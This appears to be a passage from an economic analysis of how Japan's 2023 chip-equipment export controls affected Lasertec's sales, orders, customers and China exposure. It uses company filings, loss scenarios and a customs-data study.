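Lasertec filed its annual securities report on 28 September 2023, two months after the rule took effect. In these reports, Japanese companies list the risks that their managers think could seriously affect results. Lasertec's list included swings in the chip market, shortages of special parts and earthquakes, but not export controls. The closest item was a general warning that unexpected changes in laws or regulations could disrupt sales abroad. Lasertec repeated the warning word for word a year later.

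Lasertec (2023) did not mention the rule in its letter to shareholders either. It forecast sales of 190 billion yen for fiscal 2024, 24% more than the year before. Actual sales were 213.5 billion yen.

The letter did report a 42% fall in orders in fiscal 2023. Lasertec said demand for phones and computers had dropped after the pandemic, so memory makers had cut their investment sharply and processor makers had postponed theirs. The timing supports this explanation. Lasertec lowered its forecast for the year's orders from 300 billion yen to 180 billion with its half-year results, before METI had published even a draft of the rule.

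Lasertec didn't mention the rule, but that is weak evidence because the general warning would cover a refused licence. The sales forecast is better evidence because Lasertec knew what the rule required when it made the forecast.

### Five years of sales and orders

The figures below are consolidated, so they include Lasertec's foreign subsidiaries. The company's fiscal 2024 filing also gives sales of 201.4 billion yen for the parent company alone. The fiscal 2025 figures come from Quartr's *Lasertec (6920) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, and the latest backlog and forecast come from Quartr's *Lasertec Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

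| Fiscal year | Sales (billion yen) | Change in sales | New orders (billion yen) | Unfilled orders at year end (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 90.4 | +28.7% | 323.8 | 369.2 |
| 2023 | 152.8 | +69.1% | 186.6 | 402.9 |
| 2024 | 213.5 | +39.7% | 272.8 | 462.2 |
| 2025 | 251.5 | +17.8% | 105.2 | 315.9 |
| 2026 | 230.5 | −8.3% | 237.5 | 322.9 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 290.0 | +25.8% | | |

Sales are slow to reflect the rule's effect. In 2024 Lasertec's customers waited an average of 18 months to two years between order and delivery, so most sales in the rule's first year came from orders placed before it took effect. A refused licence could still have stopped one of these deliveries, because Lasertec needs the licence when it ships the tool.

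Orders respond sooner than sales, and they fell by 61%, or 167.5 billion yen, in fiscal 2025. The rule is a poor explanation for a fall that large, because the drop was more than 13 times Lasertec's sales the year before in the whole region that includes China. Orders then more than doubled in fiscal 2026, even though METI had not relaxed its controls on mask inspection equipment.

Customers' investment cycles explain both movements better. According to *Lasertec reports strong Q1 results, exceeding market expectations*, a November 2025 article, the company said that mask shops had finished their first round of purchases and that it expected more demand from chip factories in 2026. The recovery came roughly when Lasertec had predicted. Sales fell in fiscal 2026 because orders had been weak the year before, as Lasertec told its shareholders.

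### Three customers

Lasertec depends on three chipmakers: TSMC of Taiwan, Intel of the United States and Samsung of South Korea. The table shows each company's purchases in billions of yen and its share of Lasertec's consolidated sales.

| Customer | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 18.8 (20.8%) | 51.8 (33.9%) | 68.0 (31.9%) |
| Intel | 28.6 (31.6%) | 48.0 (31.4%) | 59.2 (27.7%) |
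| Samsung | 21.8 (24.1%) | 17.9 (11.7%) | 49.1 (23.0%) |
| All three | 69.2 (76.5%) | 117.7 (77.0%) | 176.3 (82.6%) |

These three companies accounted for 97% of the growth in Lasertec's sales in fiscal 2024. All are based in places eligible for the simpler bulk licences, and there is no sign that the new paperwork held back their purchases. Lasertec's sales to Taiwan rose by 42% that year, and its sales to South Korea more than doubled.

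### How much could Lasertec lose in China?

Lasertec's annual securities reports include sales to China in "Other Asia", which excludes Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and do not list them separately. Sales to this region fell from 15.2 billion yen in fiscal 2023, or 9.9% of total sales, to 12.7 billion yen in fiscal 2024, or 5.9%.

China's true share was probably smaller, because the region also includes Singapore and Malaysia, where Lasertec has customers. However, Lasertec sorts sales by the customer's location, and if it counts a South Korean company's Chinese factory as South Korean, the figure leaves out some shipments to China.

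The argument that the rule cost Lasertec little depends on two premises: China had hardly any EUV masks to inspect, and it bought mostly uncontrolled tools from Lasertec.

The claim about EUV masks is well supported. Chinese chipmakers cannot lawfully buy EUV machines, and a factory without one has no use for EUV masks in production. In June 2026 the United States alleged that an EUV machine had reached China, which ASML denied. Even if the allegation is true, a single machine would need too few masks to create a market like Taiwan's.

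China's own development of EUV technology is a better reason for doubt. The Chinese teams working on EUV inspection might have wanted a Lasertec tool to study or to test their masks. But at their early stage, they might have bought only one or two machines for a laboratory, rather than the larger number a factory would need.

Lasertec does not break down its sales in each country by product, so it is harder to check what China bought. The company has offices in seven Chinese cities, which suggests that it services many tools there, even though China has no EUV production. Some are probably SICA tools for silicon carbide wafers. Worldwide orders for the SICA88 grew about fivefold in fiscal 2022, as makers of power chips for electric cars expanded.

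Silicon carbide cannot explain all of Other Asia's purchases, though. Wafer inspection tools of every kind averaged only 5% of Lasertec's sales over fiscal 2022 to 2024, or roughly 23 billion yen worldwide over the three years. Other Asia alone bought about that much semiconductor equipment from Lasertec in fiscal 2023 and 2024. Since other regions also bought wafer tools, a good part of Other Asia's purchases must have been tools for inspecting masks or blanks.

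Most of the mask tools that went to China were probably for DUV masks, which Chinese factories use in large numbers. The most likely losses are therefore sales to DUV mask makers of the MATRICS X8ULTRA, which probably needs a licence. Such a buyer might settle for an uncontrolled MATRICS model, in which case Lasertec would lose only part of the sale's value.

### An estimate of the loss

A simple formula gives the size of the possible loss:

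share of sales lost = China's share of sales × controlled share of those sales × share refused

The calculation below uses sales in fiscal 2023, the last year before the rule. The 9.9% is the published figure for all of Other Asia, and every other input is an assumption.

| Case | China's share of sales | Controlled share | Share refused | Sales lost | Loss in billion yen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
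| Low | 5% | 10% | 50% | 0.25% | 0.4 |
| Middle | 9.9% | 25% | 50% | 1.2% | 1.9 |
| High | 9.9% | 50% | 100% | 5.0% | 7.6 |
| Upper limit | 9.9% | 100% | 100% | 9.9% | 15.2 |

A loss of about 1% or less seems most likely. The high case would require half of the region's purchases to be controlled tools bound for China, which seems unlikely because China had no EUV production. The upper limit would mean Lasertec lost all its business in the region, yet it still sold 12.7 billion yen of products and services there the following year.

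Lasertec's sales to Other Asia fell by 2.5 billion yen in the rule's first year, equal to 1.6% of the company's total sales the year before. The rule may have caused some of this fall, but so may the timing of deliveries. Lasertec's most expensive tools cost so much that moving a few deliveries from one year to the next can change its annual results. Its service revenue in the region rose by 39%, so any licences needed for spare parts did not stop maintenance work there from growing.

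A harsher test is to assume that sales to Other Asia would otherwise have grown by 40%, as Lasertec's total sales did. They would have reached 21.2 billion yen, making the shortfall 8.5 billion yen, or 4% of total fiscal 2024 sales. This almost certainly exaggerates the damage, because the growth elsewhere came from chipmakers buying tools for EUV production.

The estimate covers only business that Lasertec already had. If China starts making chips with its own EUV machines, its chipmakers will want tools like ACTIS, and the rule could then cost Lasertec much more.

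### What the trade statistics can measure

In *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, the economists Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi looked for the rule's effect in monthly customs records of Japanese exports to 151 countries from January 2021 to December 2023. They studied two customs categories. One covers all equipment for making chips, with exports of about 19 billion dollars in 2022. The other covers equipment for inspecting wafers, chips or masks, with about 2 billion dollars. China and Hong Kong took 30% of the manufacturing equipment and 20% of the inspection equipment.

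The economists compared exports to China with exports to the 42 places eligible for the simpler bulk licences. They also compared chip equipment with similar goods that the rule did not cover, using 27 other types of machinery for the manufacturing category and eight other types of instrument for the inspection category. If Japan's exports of chip equipment to China fell relative to both, the rule would be a likely cause.

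The statistical model accounts for each country's usual demand for each product, worldwide swings in demand for a product, and monthly changes in a country's total purchases. It also accounts separately for the American controls of October 2022. The model estimates one effect for April to July 2023, after METI had announced the rule, and another from August, when the rule was in force. A coefficient *b* corresponds to a change of e^*b* − 1, so a coefficient of 0.741 means that exports were 110% higher than the comparison predicts.

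| Japanese exports | April to July 2023 | August to December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing equipment to China | 0.191 (+21%) | 0.562 (+75%) |
| Manufacturing equipment to other countries outside the 42 | −0.367 (−31%) | 0.500 (+65%) |
| Inspection equipment to China | −0.121 (not significant) | 0.741 (+110%) |
| Inspection equipment to other countries outside the 42 | −0.101 (not significant) | −0.764 (−53%) |

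The increases in exports to China after July remained when the economists allowed for seasonal patterns or for existing trends in each country's purchases. These versions gave increases of 79% and 91% for inspection equipment going to China. The increase in manufacturing equipment exports to the other countries outside the 42 was no longer statistically significant once the economists allowed for existing trends.

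A licence requirement is unlikely to have doubled exports. Hayakawa and colleagues think China bought more inspection equipment that the rule did not cover, since without EUV machines it may not need EUV mask inspection. The figures are also relative to the comparison group, whose own imports of inspection equipment dipped after July. China's purchases were already moving differently from the comparison group's before the announcement, so it is harder to attribute the later change to the rule.

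The customs categories are too broad to show what happened to Lasertec's sales. Japan and China each use a single code for all the inspection equipment, so their records don't distinguish tools for EUV masks from tools for ordinary wafers, or one company's tools from another's. Japan exported roughly 50 billion yen of inspection equipment to China in 2022, and Lasertec would account for less than a third of that even if all its Other Asia sales had come from China. Growth in other companies' exports could easily hide a complete halt in Lasertec's sales of controlled equipment.

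Lasertec also affects the comparison group. Its biggest customers are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so a few large deliveries to them can make exports to China look relatively weak, and a gap between those deliveries can make exports to China look relatively strong. The study covers only five months under the rule, a short time for a business whose machines are so expensive and take so long to deliver.

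Exports of inspection equipment to Israel jumped briefly between the announcement of the rule and its start. Israel is not among the 42 eligible places, and Intel has a large factory at Kiryat Gat, where Lasertec has an office. Lasertec may have hurried some deliveries to avoid the new licence requirement, but this is a guess, because customs records do not identify the exporter. If it is right, and if Lasertec counts Israel as part of Other Asia, the rush could also explain some of the region's fall in sales the following year.

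The results are mixed across the ten codes that Chinese import records use for manufacturing equipment. Imports from Japan of physical vapour deposition tools, which lay down thin films, fell by about 65% relative to the comparison. Imports of one class of lithography machine rose about fivefold. Hayakawa and colleagues suggest that these were older models not covered by the controls, which Chinese factories may have wanted for making power chips for electric cars.

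Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip equipment, was much better placed to benefit from this demand for older technology. It sells coating, deposition and etching tools, which factories need for old chips as well as new ones. China accounted for more than 40% of its sales in the year to March 2024, so a broader Japanese rule could have hurt it badly. Lasertec's growth that year came from EUV customers outside China.
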